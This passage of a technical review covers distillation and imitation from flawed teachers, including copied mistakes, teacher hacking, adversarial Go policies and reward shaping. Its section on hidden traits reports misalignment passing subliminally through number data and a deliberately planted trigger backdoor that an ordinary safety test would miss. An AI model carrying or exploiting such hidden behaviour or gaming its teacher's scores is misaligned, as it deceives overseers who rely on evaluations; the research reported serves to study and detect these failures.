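| Solution to another problem | 32% | 91% |

The teacher's advantage comes from information the student will never have, so the student can't simply copy it. The advantage is also largest on wrong answers, and about 70% of the training attempts never reached a right answer. With a 4-billion-parameter model, the advantage on wrong answers shrank to 67% against 50%. The improvement from self-distillation also shrank as the models got larger, from 3.05 points with 1.7 billion parameters to 1.98 with 4 billion and 0.14 with 8 billion.

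A teacher that has the solution can recover from a mistake without noticing it, by using the solution to solve the problem again. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (Qiu and Agarwal, 2026) found that having the solution greatly improved recovery. But when asked whether a passage was correct so far, teachers with the solution flagged only 13% to 25.5% of the passages that contained an error. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (Maniparambil, Rai and colleagues, 2026) examined the scores that teachers give to each token. Reading the solution barely changed the teacher's scores at the student's errors, and average scores did not reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

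Other tests removed the solution from what the teacher saw, to measure how much of the student's improvement depended on it. Qwen3 models can answer directly or reason at length first, which is called thinking mode. Qiu and Agarwal got the largest lasting gains when a teacher in thinking mode scored a student that answered directly. In this setup, students whose teachers saw only the problem did better than students whose teachers also saw the solution, by 15.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 8.6 for the 8-billion-parameter model. The differences were small and mixed when the students were tested in thinking mode. Most of the gain therefore came from the teacher's thinking mode.

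*What Does Privileged Information Add to On-Policy Self-Distillation?* (Zhang, Chow and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar but less negative conclusion. Qwen3-1.7B improved by 1.8 points with no solution, 1.7 with the answer to a different problem, and 3.1 with a polished solution. The 1.3-point advantage of the polished solution over no solution was not statistically significant after correcting for tests of six kinds of information. For SmolLM3-3B, a complete record of the reasoning added a clearer 2.0 points after 50 training steps, but after 100 steps every version was worse than the untrained model.

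Privileged information can also make the student worse. Robert and Qader's review reports that Kaur and colleagues found it reduced accuracy by up to 17% in relative terms in models trained to reason at length, although it helped models tuned to follow instructions. A teacher that knows the answer is unlikely to write "wait" or "maybe", so it gives such words low scores, and the student learns to stop reconsidering. The review also cites Kim and colleagues, who found that students lost these expressions of doubt and did much worse on unfamiliar kinds of problems.

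Zhang and colleagues' experiments give some reason to question this explanation. Students improved when trained on short, direct answers but got worse when trained on long answers written in thinking mode, even though the problems and solutions were the same. But the teacher discouraged words of doubt in both cases, and discouraging them less hardly changed how often students used them. The loss of doubt may therefore be a symptom of the damage rather than its main cause.

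The harm can also take time to appear, so a short test may record only an improvement. Yu, Li and colleagues gave hints to only the teacher or only the student in *DOPD* (2026). Accuracy at first rose slightly faster than in ordinary distillation, then declined as the student's choice of tokens narrowed.

### Remedies

One remedy is to imitate the reference only where the agent can. ADVISOR, a method from Weihs and colleagues, trains an additional policy to predict the reference's actions from what the agent sees. The agent imitates the reference where these predictions are good and learns from outcomes elsewhere. In the door puzzle, the predictions would always be poor, so the agent would learn from its winnings and could discover the safe payment. Across thirteen tasks, mostly navigation, ADVISOR did better than imitation, outcome rewards or fixed combinations of the two.

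Hossain and colleagues apply a similar idea to language models. Their method, OASIS, has the student attempt each problem eight times and trains only on the shortest attempt with a right answer. The teacher reads another of the student's attempts, usually a failed one, so nobody has to supply a worked solution. OASIS improved three sizes of Qwen3 by 3.2 to 3.8 points and beat ordinary self-distillation by 3.05 points on the largest. Generating the attempts takes more computation, and the student learns nothing from problems it never solves. OASIS also excludes wrong answers from training, but on-policy distillation helps most on those, according to work by Armandpour and colleagues that Robert and Qader cite.

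*MASS* (Liu, Noroozi and Madhow, 2026) makes the teacher depend less on one particular solution by hiding different parts of the solution from several copies of the teacher and averaging their probabilities. It scored 4.3 to 5.2 points higher than ordinary self-distillation on three sizes of Qwen3 and one OLMo model, and it kept improving after the ordinary method had peaked. However, the main comparison was with other methods that use privileged information, so it doesn't show how much of the gain required a solution at all. Baseline results also vary between studies. On the same three competitions, ordinary self-distillation improved Qwen3-8B by 3.0 points in the MASS tests but by only 0.14 in the OASIS tests, a difference about as large as OASIS's own advantage.

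DOPD separates skill from information by giving the same hint to a stronger teacher and to a copy of the student. If the two assign similar probabilities to a token, the teacher's advantage over the student probably came from the hint, and DOPD trains the student only lightly on that token. If they still differ, the teacher probably has a skill worth copying. Averaged over eight benchmarks, DOPD beat ordinary on-policy distillation by 7.5 points for language models and 6.0 for models that also process images.

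Maniparambil and colleagues' method, like CriticOPD, gives the teacher a criticism to read before it scores. A model that has seen the solution writes the criticism. With criticisms by GPT-5.2, the teacher's scores changed sharply at the student's errors and gave the wrong tokens lower probability. Criticisms by Qwen3-1.7B itself had a much weaker effect, since they identified an error in the right area in only about 20% of wrong answers, compared with roughly 60% for GPT-5.2. The evidence that such scores also improve training is still preliminary.

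## How a reference's errors pass to the agent

A reference's errors can reach an agent in three ways. The agent can copy a specific mistake, such as leaving the last item off a list. It can learn behaviour that the reference scores too highly, even if the reference would never behave that way itself. Or the agent and the reference can have the same blind spot, so comparing them won't reveal it.

### Copying a specific mistake

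*ErrOPD* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether on-policy distillation passes on a mistake that students almost never make on their own. The models had to return a list of scores for eight items, such as products found by a search. The researchers trained teachers on lists, about a fifth of which stopped after the seventh item. The teachers then left out the last item in 19% to 22% of their answers, while the students on their own did so in at most one answer in about 800.

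Training lasted 42 steps of 128 answers each, and the students wrote all the answers themselves. The runs differed in the direction of the KL divergence. Reverse KL scores the tokens the student wrote, while forward KL trains the student towards the tokens the teacher would have chosen at the same points.

| Student | Teacher's error rate | Rise with forward KL (points) | Rise with reverse KL (points) |
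|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.4% | 13.4 | under 0.05 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 21.8% | 19.6 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 22.0% | 19.7 | under 0.05 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 22.0% | 16.4 | 0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 22.0% | 14.8 | −0.1 |
| Olmo-3-7B | 20.8% | 23.4 | 0 |

Forward and reverse KL differed in the same way on other mistakes. One teacher sometimes wrote database queries that requested two results instead of one. On prompts where the student had to choose between one and two results, training with forward KL raised its error rate from zero to 13.5%, while reverse KL left it at zero.

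Forward KL can teach a student to err where the teacher does without passing on the exact mistake. Another teacher sometimes replaced the seventh item's ID with one particular false ID, ten tokens long. Students trained with forward KL gave a false ID in 12.3% of answers, but never the teacher's false ID. They had learned to depart from the real ID and then made up the rest, so a developer who searched only for the teacher's false ID would have missed all of these errors.

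### Why the direction matters

The teacher gives the mistake a high score under reverse KL too, but the student hardly responds to it. Suppose the student makes the mistake with probability p and the teacher with probability q. Each time the student reaches the decision, training changes the log-odds of the mistake, log(p / (1 − p)), by an amount proportional to

```
reverse KL:   2 × p × (1 − p) × [ log-odds(q) − log-odds(p) ]
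forward KL:   2 × (q − p)
```

If q is 0.20 and p is 0.0007, the change is 0.008 under reverse KL and 0.40 under forward KL, almost 50 times as much. If p is 0.10 instead, the changes are much closer, at 0.15 and 0.20. Reverse KL averages over the student's own choices, so a choice the student makes once in 1,400 visits has little effect, no matter how highly the teacher scores it.

Li and colleagues tested this explanation by enlarging reverse KL's update to the size it would have had under forward KL, without changing its direction. They did this only at the point where the student decides whether to end the list, which is about 0.6% of all tokens. The mistake then appeared in 20% of Qwen3's answers and 24% of Llama's. When they only tripled the update at that point, it appeared in 7% of Qwen3's answers. When they instead shrank forward KL's update there to reverse KL's size, the error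 rate fell by about half for Qwen3 and to zero for Llama.

These tests used a form of reverse KL that scores every token the student could have written, so the student's failure to sample the mistake can't explain the results. The formulas predict speed less reliably, because updates elsewhere in the text also change the decision.

### When reverse KL passes on mistakes

Reverse KL often only delays the copying. When Li and colleagues extended training to 210 steps, three of eight Qwen3 students ended up making the mistake about as often as the teacher, while the other five almost never made it. On the same task, two of eight Olmo students and one of 24 Llama students also came to make it about as often as the teacher. The absence of the mistake after a short training run is therefore weak evidence that a longer run would avoid it.

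A student that already makes the mistake, even very rarely, copies it much sooner. Over 42 training steps, the average error rate rose by 1 point in Qwen3 students that started at 0.05%, and by 11.7 points in those that started at 0.11%. Before training, a developer would need about 2,700 sampled answers to have a 95% chance of seeing a mistake that occurs 0.11% of the time.

A reference can correct one of an agent's errors while passing on another. One student often continued past the end of the list and never stopped early. The faulty teacher corrected the overruns, but the student then began to leave out the last item in 9% of its answers. A teacher without the fault corrected the overruns just as completely and caused almost no early stops.

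All these mistakes were artificial, and each depended on a single decision. In a mathematics experiment with about 57 times the training budget, a student trained with reverse KL adopted most of its teacher's characteristic phrases, including ones that never appeared in 1,024 of its earlier answers. The delay may therefore not apply to a teacher's ordinary habits.

Standard tests can miss copied mistakes. Evaluators often use greedy decoding, in which a model writes its most likely token at every step. A model that stops a list early 20% of the time is still more likely to continue, so its greedy answer is a complete list. Qwen3 students that made the mistake as often as their teacher still scored nearly perfectly on list validity under greedy decoding. Sampling several answers per question reveals the problem.

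Choosing which saved version of a student to keep can also hide the fault. Li and colleagues studied 13 groups of saved versions that included both healthy and failing ones. Ranking versions by the quality of their readable answers picked a failing version 62% of the time, compared with 30% for a random choice. Scoring unreadable answers as zero never picked a failing version. The 62% is very uncertain with only 13 groups, but the first method fails because it ignores the unreadable answers, where the fault appears.

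### Traits hidden in unrelated data

In all these cases, the mistake was visible in what the teacher would have written. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) found in *Subliminal Learning* that a student can also pick up a trait from text that shows no sign of it. A teacher that preferred owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The work appeared in Nature in 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

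Harmful traits passed in the same way. According to Nature Asia, students trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher produced harmful text, even though the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Reading or filtering the data would not have prevented this. Cloud and colleagues found the effect only when teacher and student started from the same base model. This is common in distillation, where the teacher is often a further-trained version of the student model.

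Researchers still disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue that it depends on training with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. LoRA's rank sets how complex the added change can be. In one of their experiments, Qwen2.5-7B named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it did so in 50.4% of answers at rank 32 and 22.0% at rank 256. Across the animals they tested, the effect disappeared when they trained all of the model's weights.

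The effect also depended on the instructions at the start of the conversation. When the researchers removed the standard instructions used in training, the rank-32 student's share fell from 50.4% to 12.9%. This is good evidence that the effect is fragile in small open models. It doesn't establish whether the effect is also fragile in the GPT-4.1 models, where Cloud and colleagues found it reliably, because OpenAI does not disclose how its training service works.

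Reverse KL may not protect against this. Li and colleagues cite Askin and colleagues, who found that on-policy distillation with reverse KL passed on hidden misalignment more strongly than ordinary training on a teacher's text did. They suggest such a trait may depend on decisions the student makes often, like the early stopping that came with the fix for overrunning.

Someone can also plant a hidden behaviour deliberately. Song and Zheng describe an experiment in which a teacher behaved harmfully whenever a prompt contained a certain trigger. Its student learned to do the same. The student also got better at refusing harmful requests that lacked the trigger, so an ordinary safety test would have shown an improvement. The attack required tampering with both the teacher and the training prompts. Limiting the size of the token scores delayed the transfer in some runs but did not reliably prevent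 it.

### Exploiting errors in the scores

An agent that copies its reference's mistakes is usually no worse than the reference, but one that exploits errors in the reference's scores can be much worse. The more actions an agent tries, the more its best score reflects those errors. Suppose ten actions each have a true value of 0.50, and the reference's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten estimates is 0.58 on average. With 1,000 actions it is 0.66, although every action is still worth 0.50.

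In *On Teacher Hacking in Language Model Distillation*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) tested whether a student model can get closer to its teacher while moving away from what the teacher was supposed to represent, which they call teacher hacking. Developers normally can't measure how far the student is from that target, so the researchers built a setting where they could.

1. They chose a model with 3 billion parameters, Flan-T5-XL, to stand for the truth, and called it the oracle.
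2. They trained a teacher with 800 million parameters on a limited number of the oracle's answers, which made it an imperfect copy.
3. They gave a student with 250 million parameters a first round of training on the oracle's answers, then trained it to match the teacher's token probabilities.
4. During the last stage, they measured the student's distance from both the teacher and the oracle on prompts that they had kept out of training.

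The main task was summarizing news articles. When the student trained on one fixed set of teacher-written summaries for 50 passes, its distance from the teacher kept falling, but its distance from the oracle fell at first and then rose. Unlike in ordinary overfitting, where a student does well on its training prompts and badly on new ones, this student kept getting better at imitating the teacher on new prompts. A developer who could measure only that imitation would have seen steady progress.

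Fresh data prevented the problem. When the teacher or the student wrote new summaries for every pass, the student moved closer to both the teacher and the oracle throughout. Replacing 10% of the fixed data with fresh student answers stopped the distance from the oracle from rising, and replacing 50% removed the effect. With fixed data, stopping after one to three passes also avoided it. More varied prompts or several answers per prompt reduced it, although variety made almost no difference in translation.

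Tiapkin and colleagues also propose a warning sign that doesn't require an oracle. On a log-log plot against training time, the student's distance from the teacher fell in a straight line when the data was fresh. With fixed data, it departed from that line at about the time teacher hacking began.

The models were small, and the true target was similarity to another model rather than summary quality. The boundary with overfitting was also less clear for some smaller students. With one teacher, the student's distance from the teacher stopped falling, and with another it rose slightly, which the researchers classed as overfitting.

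Training a student on its own fresh answers does not always stop it from exploiting its teacher's errors. The Qwen3-1.7B-Base student that collapsed into repetition had trained on its own new answers throughout. Tiapkin and colleagues' students, by contrast, had already learned from the oracle's answers, so they probably wrote little text that a teacher would overrate. Even with fresh data, a student that matches its teacher perfectly is still as far from the oracle as the teacher is.

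### A blind spot that self-play does not reveal

An oracle makes a teacher's errors measurable, but the strongest Go programs had no better player to check them, and they turned out to share a serious flaw. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary, a program built solely to beat KataGo. KataGo is the strongest publicly available Go program and learned by playing itself, as AlphaZero did. The adversary trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and could consult KataGo's network during its own search.

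Players capture stones in Go by surrounding them. The adversary lets KataGo build a ring of stones around one of the adversary's own groups, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo misses many chances to save the ring, and for most of the game it usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, it can stay high for many moves after the game is beyond saving.

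| KataGo's search per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 simulations | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million simulations | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million simulations | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 simulations, and running 10 million takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Expert iteration relies on search to improve on the network, but in this case even an extremely long search usually failed to correct the network's error.

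The adversary plays Go poorly and loses to human amateurs, but its strategy is simple enough for people to learn. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied its games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help.

Other programs had the same flaw. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low because the adversary had learned to exploit KataGo's particular responses. People who adapted the strategy as they played beat both programs, as well as Sai and FineArt. Comparing several strong programs is therefore an unreliable check. Bratko and Guid's argument that a weak engine can rank stronger players requires the engine's mistakes to be independent of the players', but these programs had learned in much the same way.

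If KataGo graded another Go agent, it would deduct little or nothing when the agent ignored the danger to a ring of its own stones until it was almost too late. It might even deduct points for a move to save the ring, since KataGo's estimates would show the move as wasted. An agent trained on those scores would learn the same flaw, and its agreement with KataGo would increase.

AlphaZero's method uses game results to correct its value estimates, but only for positions that come up in its games. If both players treat a ring as safe, neither has a reason to attack it, so the ring survives and the result seems to confirm the wrong estimate. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, also consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent with the same strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. This remains a hypothesis, since they did not train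 a comparable program by another method.

### Attempts to remove the flaw

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. Soon the original adversary almost never won. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved program. It still won by capturing rings, and it won 47% of games when the program used 4,096 simulations per move.

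Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers trained a new Go program based on a vision transformer, because the weakness might have come from KataGo's use of a convolutional network. Convolutional networks combine information from small neighbourhoods of the board, which could make a large ring hard to recognize.

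| Defence | Attacker | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from ring positions (KataGo, May 2024) | Retrained adversary | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Adversary from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New adversary | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | New adversary | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained adversary | 65,536 | 78% |

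All these attackers captured rings, though the size of the ring and the stones inside it varied. Humans find the variations about equally easy to defend against, but a program that had learned to handle one often failed against the next. The defences still made attacks harder. After nine rounds, the new adversary was almost harmless against a program running 4,096 simulations, though the adversary from the last round was not.

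Training a defence against a known attack took little computation, while finding new attacks took 18 times as much. One adversary exploited a different kind of flaw, beating a December 2023 version of KataGo in 91% of games at 512 simulations by getting it to give away two stones for no reason.

*ResTNet* (2024) reports more success with a network that combines convolutional and transformer layers. The network greatly reduced the success rate of the ring attack, which had averaged 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues note that this kind of network was still vulnerable in some ring positions. Resistance to an existing adversary is also limited evidence of robustness, because Tseng and colleagues' own defended programs usually beat the adversaries they had trained against but lost to new ones.

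### Errors that fade, persist or grow

Further self-play removes some flaws. Wang and colleagues found that an attack on an early version of KataGo worked poorly against later ones. But the adversary that beat the final version also beat one from about a quarter of the way through training, so the ring flaw had persisted through most of KataGo's development. Training on game results tends to correct errors that lose games in training, so errors that neither player exploits can last indefinitely.

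Copied mistakes tend to persist at about the teacher's rate. When Li and colleagues continued forward-KL training for 210 steps, the Qwen3 students left out the last item in 12% of answers at step 42 and in about 20% to 21% from step 84 on, while the teacher left it out in 19.4%. More training with the same teacher cannot be expected to remove such a mistake, because a student without it would match the teacher less well.

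Other errors grow. In teacher hacking, the student's distance from the oracle kept rising with further passes over the same fixed data, even though training rewarded only matching the teacher. Errors can also grow when training rewards the student for going beyond the teacher, as a method called ExOPD does. ExOPD looks at how the teacher differs from the student's starting version and pushes the student further in the same direction, by a factor λ. At a decision between a mistake and a correct choice, the student's target becomes

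```
log-odds(target) = λ × log-odds(teacher) − (λ − 1) × log-odds(start)
```

With λ at 1, the student's target error rate is the teacher's error rate. With λ at 1.4, the target is 47% if the teacher errs 20% of the time and the student started at 1%. Li and colleagues tested this with a Qwen3 student whose error rate started at 1.3%. That rate rose by 19.8 points with λ at 1. With λ at 1.4, it rose by 48.1 points and ended at more than twice the teacher's rate.

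## Combining a flawed reference with real outcomes

Some training methods combine a reference with real results, so that the reference speeds up learning and the results can still overrule its errors.

### Shaping the reward

Sun, Bagnell and Boots (2018), in *Truncated Horizon Policy Search*, build on a result that Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999. In potential-based shaping, the agent receives its ordinary reward r at each step plus the change in the reference's value estimate, written Φ and called the potential:

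```
shaped reward = r + Φ(next situation) − Φ(current situation)
```

The potential is zero once the task is over. During an episode, the agent gains each estimate when it enters a situation and gives it back when it leaves. Only the estimate for the starting situation remains:

```
sum of shaped rewards = sum of ordinary rewards − Φ(start)
```

Every policy's expected total falls by the same amount, so the policies keep their order however bad the reference is.

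Suppose an agent chooses between two branches. Branch A leads to a result of 1 and branch B to a result of 0.6, but the reference values A at 0.2, B at 0.9 and the start at 0.5.

| | Branch A | Branch B |
|---|---|---|
| Shaped reward for entering the branch | 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = +0.4 |
| Shaped reward for finishing | 1 − 0.2 = +0.8 | 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3 |
| Total | +0.5 | +0.1 |

An agent that looks one step ahead and trusts the reference picks B, while one that follows both branches to the end picks A and gets totals that differ by 0.4, the true difference.

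Without the subtraction, the agent would gain Φ every time it entered a situation, so it could move back and forth between two situations that the reference rates highly and collect reward forever. With the subtraction, the shaping reward over any loop adds up to zero. The mathematics agents that learned only to rephrase the question had a reward without this subtraction.

Although the reference's estimates cancel in the total, they still help the agent learn. If the only ordinary reward comes at the end, an untrained agent learns nothing until it succeeds by accident. Shaped rewards guide it from the first step. A good reference also removes noise, as control variates do in poker. If its values are exact, the agent can find the best action from the next shaped reward alone.

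### How far to look ahead

Most references are neither exact nor useless, which suggests looking ahead a limited distance. Sun and colleagues' method, THOR, shapes the reward with the reference's values and trains the agent to maximize the total over the next k steps:

```
k-step total = r_1 + ... + r_k + Φ(situation after k steps) − Φ(current situation)
```

When k is 1, this method is AggreVaTe, which relies on the reference to evaluate everything after the next action. It becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a shaped reward when k equals the length of the task.

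The theory behind THOR discounts rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay. If the reference's values are off by ε, a one-step learner can end up worse than the best policy by an amount proportional to ε × γ / (1 − γ). For a learner that looks k steps ahead, the shortfall is at most proportional to

```
ε × γ^k / (1 − γ^k)
```

When γ is 0.99, the factor multiplying ε is 99 for a one-step lookahead, 9.5 for ten steps and 0.6 for a hundred. A more accurate reference therefore allows a shorter lookahead for the same final quality. Shorter lookaheads are easier to learn from because chance affects each total less.

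Sun and colleagues prove the one-step result with a task in which every move leads to either a good situation with no penalty or a bad one with a penalty of 1. The reference's estimates are all close to 0.5 but slightly favour the bad situations, so a one-step learner chooses a bad situation at every move and the penalties add up. If it looked two steps ahead, it would count the real penalty of the next situation and avoid the mistake.

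Sun and colleagues ran every method with 25 random seeds on simulated control tasks. They trained an expert by reinforcement learning, estimated its values from recordings of its behaviour and then discarded it. The agents had only these rough estimates and their own rewards.

- In Acrobot, where the agent has to swing up a jointed arm and gets no reward until it succeeds, lookaheads longer than one step did much better than AggreVaTe. When each attempt could last only 200 steps, agents that looked 50 or 100 steps ahead also clearly beat ordinary reinforcement learning.
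- In four tasks with continuous movements, such as making a simulated leg hop, the estimates were poorer and AggreVaTe learned very little. Good results required a lookahead of about 20% to 30% of the task.
- In these same four tasks, shaping with no limit on the lookahead still beat reinforcement learning without shaping, so even poor estimates were of some use.

Developers usually don't know how wrong their reference is, so they have to find a good lookahead length k by trial, as Sun and colleagues did. A short lookahead does little to protect against the reference's errors if the only real reward comes at the end. With k at 10, an agent choosing a move 40 steps before the end gets feedback only from changes in the reference's estimates, not from the final result. AlphaZero addresses this by training the reference itself on game results.

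### Letting the agent finish some attempts

AggreVaTe has the reference finish the task after each trial action, while the older method SEARN can let the agent finish it. *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015) introduces LOLS, which mixes the two. The agent performs the task up to some step and tries every available action there. After each one, the reference finishes the task with probability β, and otherwise the agent does. The agent then learns to prefer the actions that led to the best real results.

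Their guarantee covers two comparisons at once:

```
β × [cost(agent) − cost(reference)] + (1 − β) × [total gain available from single changes] ≤ T × δ
```

T is the number of steps and δ is the agent's average error in learning which actions lead to the lowest loss. The second bracket is the sum, over all steps, of how much the agent could gain by changing its choice at that step alone. If δ is small, the agent either comes close to the reference and has little to gain from single changes, or it has beaten the reference by a clear margin.

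Chang and colleagues tested LOLS on parsing, where a program links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. They used three references: an optimal one, one that acted correctly only when the choice was obvious, and one that acted arbitrarily. The table shows the share of words linked correctly, with β set to 0.5 for the mixture.

| Reference | Reference finishes | Mixture (LOLS) | Agent finishes |
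|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 90.7% | 90.5% | 86.9% |
| Correct only when obvious | 87.1% | 90.2% | 86.8% |
| Arbitrary | 75.8% | 89.4% | 87.5% |

The mixture lost almost nothing when the reference was perfect and gained 13.6 points when the reference was arbitrary. The loss can be larger on other tasks. In labelling words by part of speech with an optimal reference, accuracy was 95.6% when the reference finished and 94.1% with the mixture.

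Chang and colleagues also prove that improvement through single changes can be extremely slow. In the worst case, each extra step in a task doubles the number of updates needed to reach a point where no single change helps, so a 30-step task could need about a billion. Trying every action also takes many completions. A sentence with 40 decisions and three actions at each requires 120, which is easy for a small parser but not for a language model that writes thousands of tokens per attempt.

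*Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023) adapts LOLS to language models by using the two signals in sequence. The model trains on the reference's values for a set number of rounds and then switches to a form of reinforcement learning. This also removes a theoretical problem that the paper identifies in how LOLS mixes the signals.

### Several imperfect experts

A developer may have several experts that are good at different parts of a task. Always following the one with the best overall record wastes the others, and a fixed mixture can be bad if even one of them is bad. Cheng, Kolobov and Agarwal (2020), in *Policy Improvement via Imitation of Multiple Oracles*, propose judging each situation by the expert that would do best from there:

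```
f(s) = max over experts k of V_k(s)
```

The agent then picks the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and resulting f. Suppose two experts would both start a task with action y. Expert 1 would then succeed 60% of the time and expert 2 would succeed 30%. After action x, which neither would choose, expert 1 would succeed 40% of the time and expert 2 would succeed 90%. The agent compares 0.9 for x with 0.6 for y and plays x. If it then does what expert 2 would do, it succeeds 90% of the time, which is better than either expert would do from the start.

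Cheng and colleagues prove that, with exact values, this policy is at least as good as every expert in every situation. In practice, their algorithm, MAMBA, has to estimate the values from outcomes. The agent acts until a random step, a randomly chosen expert finishes, and the outcome updates the estimate of that expert's value. In simulated control tasks, MAMBA learned considerably faster by using several weak experts. But taking the maximum of the estimates favors overestimates, so an expert with a few lucky results can look best.

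*Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (2023) criticizes MAMBA for depending on decent experts and for sampling them uniformly, which means it needs many rounds to find the best expert in each situation. The paper's method, RPI, adds the agent to the set of experts, so the agent can build on its own results where all the other experts are poor.

### Experts that the agent cannot copy

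A small network may be unable to represent its expert's policy, however long it trains. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) studies this kind of learner, which looks for the best policy within a limited set that may not contain an optimal one.

Even perfect knowledge of the expert's Q-values may not help such a learner. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) considers a learner that knows the true reward and can ask for the expert's exact Q-value for any action in any situation. It proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee success if the expert's policy lies outside the learner's set and the task has no special structure. The obstacle is computation rather than data, since the paper also gives a method that needs few samples but may take impractically long to run.

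If the learner can represent the expert's policy, the same information can greatly reduce the number of episodes it needs. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) constructs two-step tasks with a complicated, randomizing expert. A learner needs only a few episodes if it acts for itself and receives the expert's values. It may need arbitrarily many, depending on how complicated the expert is, if it sees only the expert's actions or gets values only for recorded demonstrations.

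Both results describe constructed worst cases, so they don't predict what will happen with a particular model. But they are consistent with language-model developers' experience that a stronger teacher sometimes adds nothing.

### How results changed backgammon openings

TD-Gammon, a backgammon program that Gerald Tesauro developed at IBM in the early 1990s, is the classic case of results taking precedence over expert judgment. His earlier program, Neurogammon, learned from moves that a human expert had labelled. TD-Gammon instead learned by playing hundreds of thousands of games against itself. After each move, it adjusted its previous estimate of the result towards its new one, and at the end of the game towards the actual result. The stronger versions also received descriptions of each position based on expert knowledge, but people did not teach them which moves to prefer.

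After an opening roll of 4-1 in backgammon, most experts at the time used the 1 to place a single checker on their own five-point. This wins an important point if the opponent doesn't hit the checker. TD-Gammon instead used the 1 to separate its two rearmost checkers. Later rollouts supported this choice, and tournament players largely adopted it. An agent graded on agreement with the experts would have lost marks for making the better move.

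The dice probably helped TD-Gammon find it. They take both players into positions that neither would have chosen, so game results test a wide range of the network's estimates. Go has no dice, which may be partly why self-play didn't fix KataGo's blind spot.

### Testing the steps that a judge proposes

For language-model agents, even a good judge often can't tell whether a step was useful. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) gives the example of a web search, whose value depends on what it returns. Rollouts before and after every step would show whether it was useful, but they would take too much compute. *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Neelgund Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a judge to decide which step to test. Its method, ProVer, adds three stages to GRPO, which gives every token of an attempt the same credit.

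1. The agent attempts a task eight times. If some attempts succeed but fewer than half do, a judge model compares one success with the failures and proposes a passage of up to four turns that may have made the difference.
2. The program restores the situation just before the passage and the situation just after it. The agent continues eight times from each.
3. If the success rate is higher after the passage, the program adds the difference to the credit for the tokens in it. Otherwise it changes nothing.

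The judge, GPT-5.4-mini in the main experiments, never sets the size of the reward. If it proposes a useless passage, that usually wastes only a few continuations. Jung and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3.5 on ALFWorld, WebShop and a task of answering questions by searching documents. The table shows average success across the three tasks.

| Training | 2B agent | 4B agent |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 54.1% | 60.1% |
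| GRPO with as many extra attempts as ProVer | 53.6% | 59.8% |
| Judge's verdicts used directly as credit | 54.3% | 62.3% |
| ProVer | 59.4% | 64.4% |

Extra attempts alone did not help, so ProVer's advantage came from where it used them. The judge's choice of passage also mattered. When the program tested random passages with the 4B agent, success on WebShop was 42.4%, compared with 47.9% for ProVer and 45.7% for plain GRPO. Results were slightly worse on all three tasks with a stronger judge, GPT-5.4, than with GPT-5.4-mini. The margins of error come from repeated evaluations, so they don't show how much results would vary between training runs.

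Estimates from eight continuations are noisy. If a passage makes no difference and the agent succeeds half the time either way, the second set of eight will still have more successes than the first in 40% of cases, and the passage will get a bonus it shouldn't. ProVer ignores negative differences, so no penalties offset these bonuses. The judge reduces this problem by proposing passages that are more likely to matter. In the question-answering task, 62.5% of its proposals had a positive estimate, compared with 19.5% of random passages.

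For the 4B agent, ProVer generated 2% to 17% more tokens than GRPO, and the judge cost between $4 and $11 over 100 training steps. Time per step rose more, by 62% in the question-answering task. The increase in tokens was probably low in ALFWorld because the agent soon succeeded at most tasks, which left few groups to test. ProVer works only where a program can restore an earlier situation exactly, as in a simulated shop.

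### Weighting a teacher's scores by results

In on-policy distillation, a student model can agree more closely with its teacher and still solve fewer problems if it adopts methods it cannot carry out. Checking whether its answers are correct helps show which methods it can use.

Xu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Aligned Reweighting for On-Policy Distillation*, use the result of each answer to decide how much to trust each score. Their method, R²-OPD, multiplies a token's score by

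```
weight = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × z × score / m))
```

Here z is +1 if the answer was right and −1 if it was wrong, and m is the median size of the scores in that answer. Positive scores count more in right answers, and negative scores in wrong ones. The program rescales the scores so that each answer has the same total influence as before. With β at 0.001, as in the experiments, a score 1,000 times the median gets a weight of 0.73 if it agrees with the result and 0.27 if it doesn't. Scores near the median get about 0.5, so the method mainly affects the largest disagreements.

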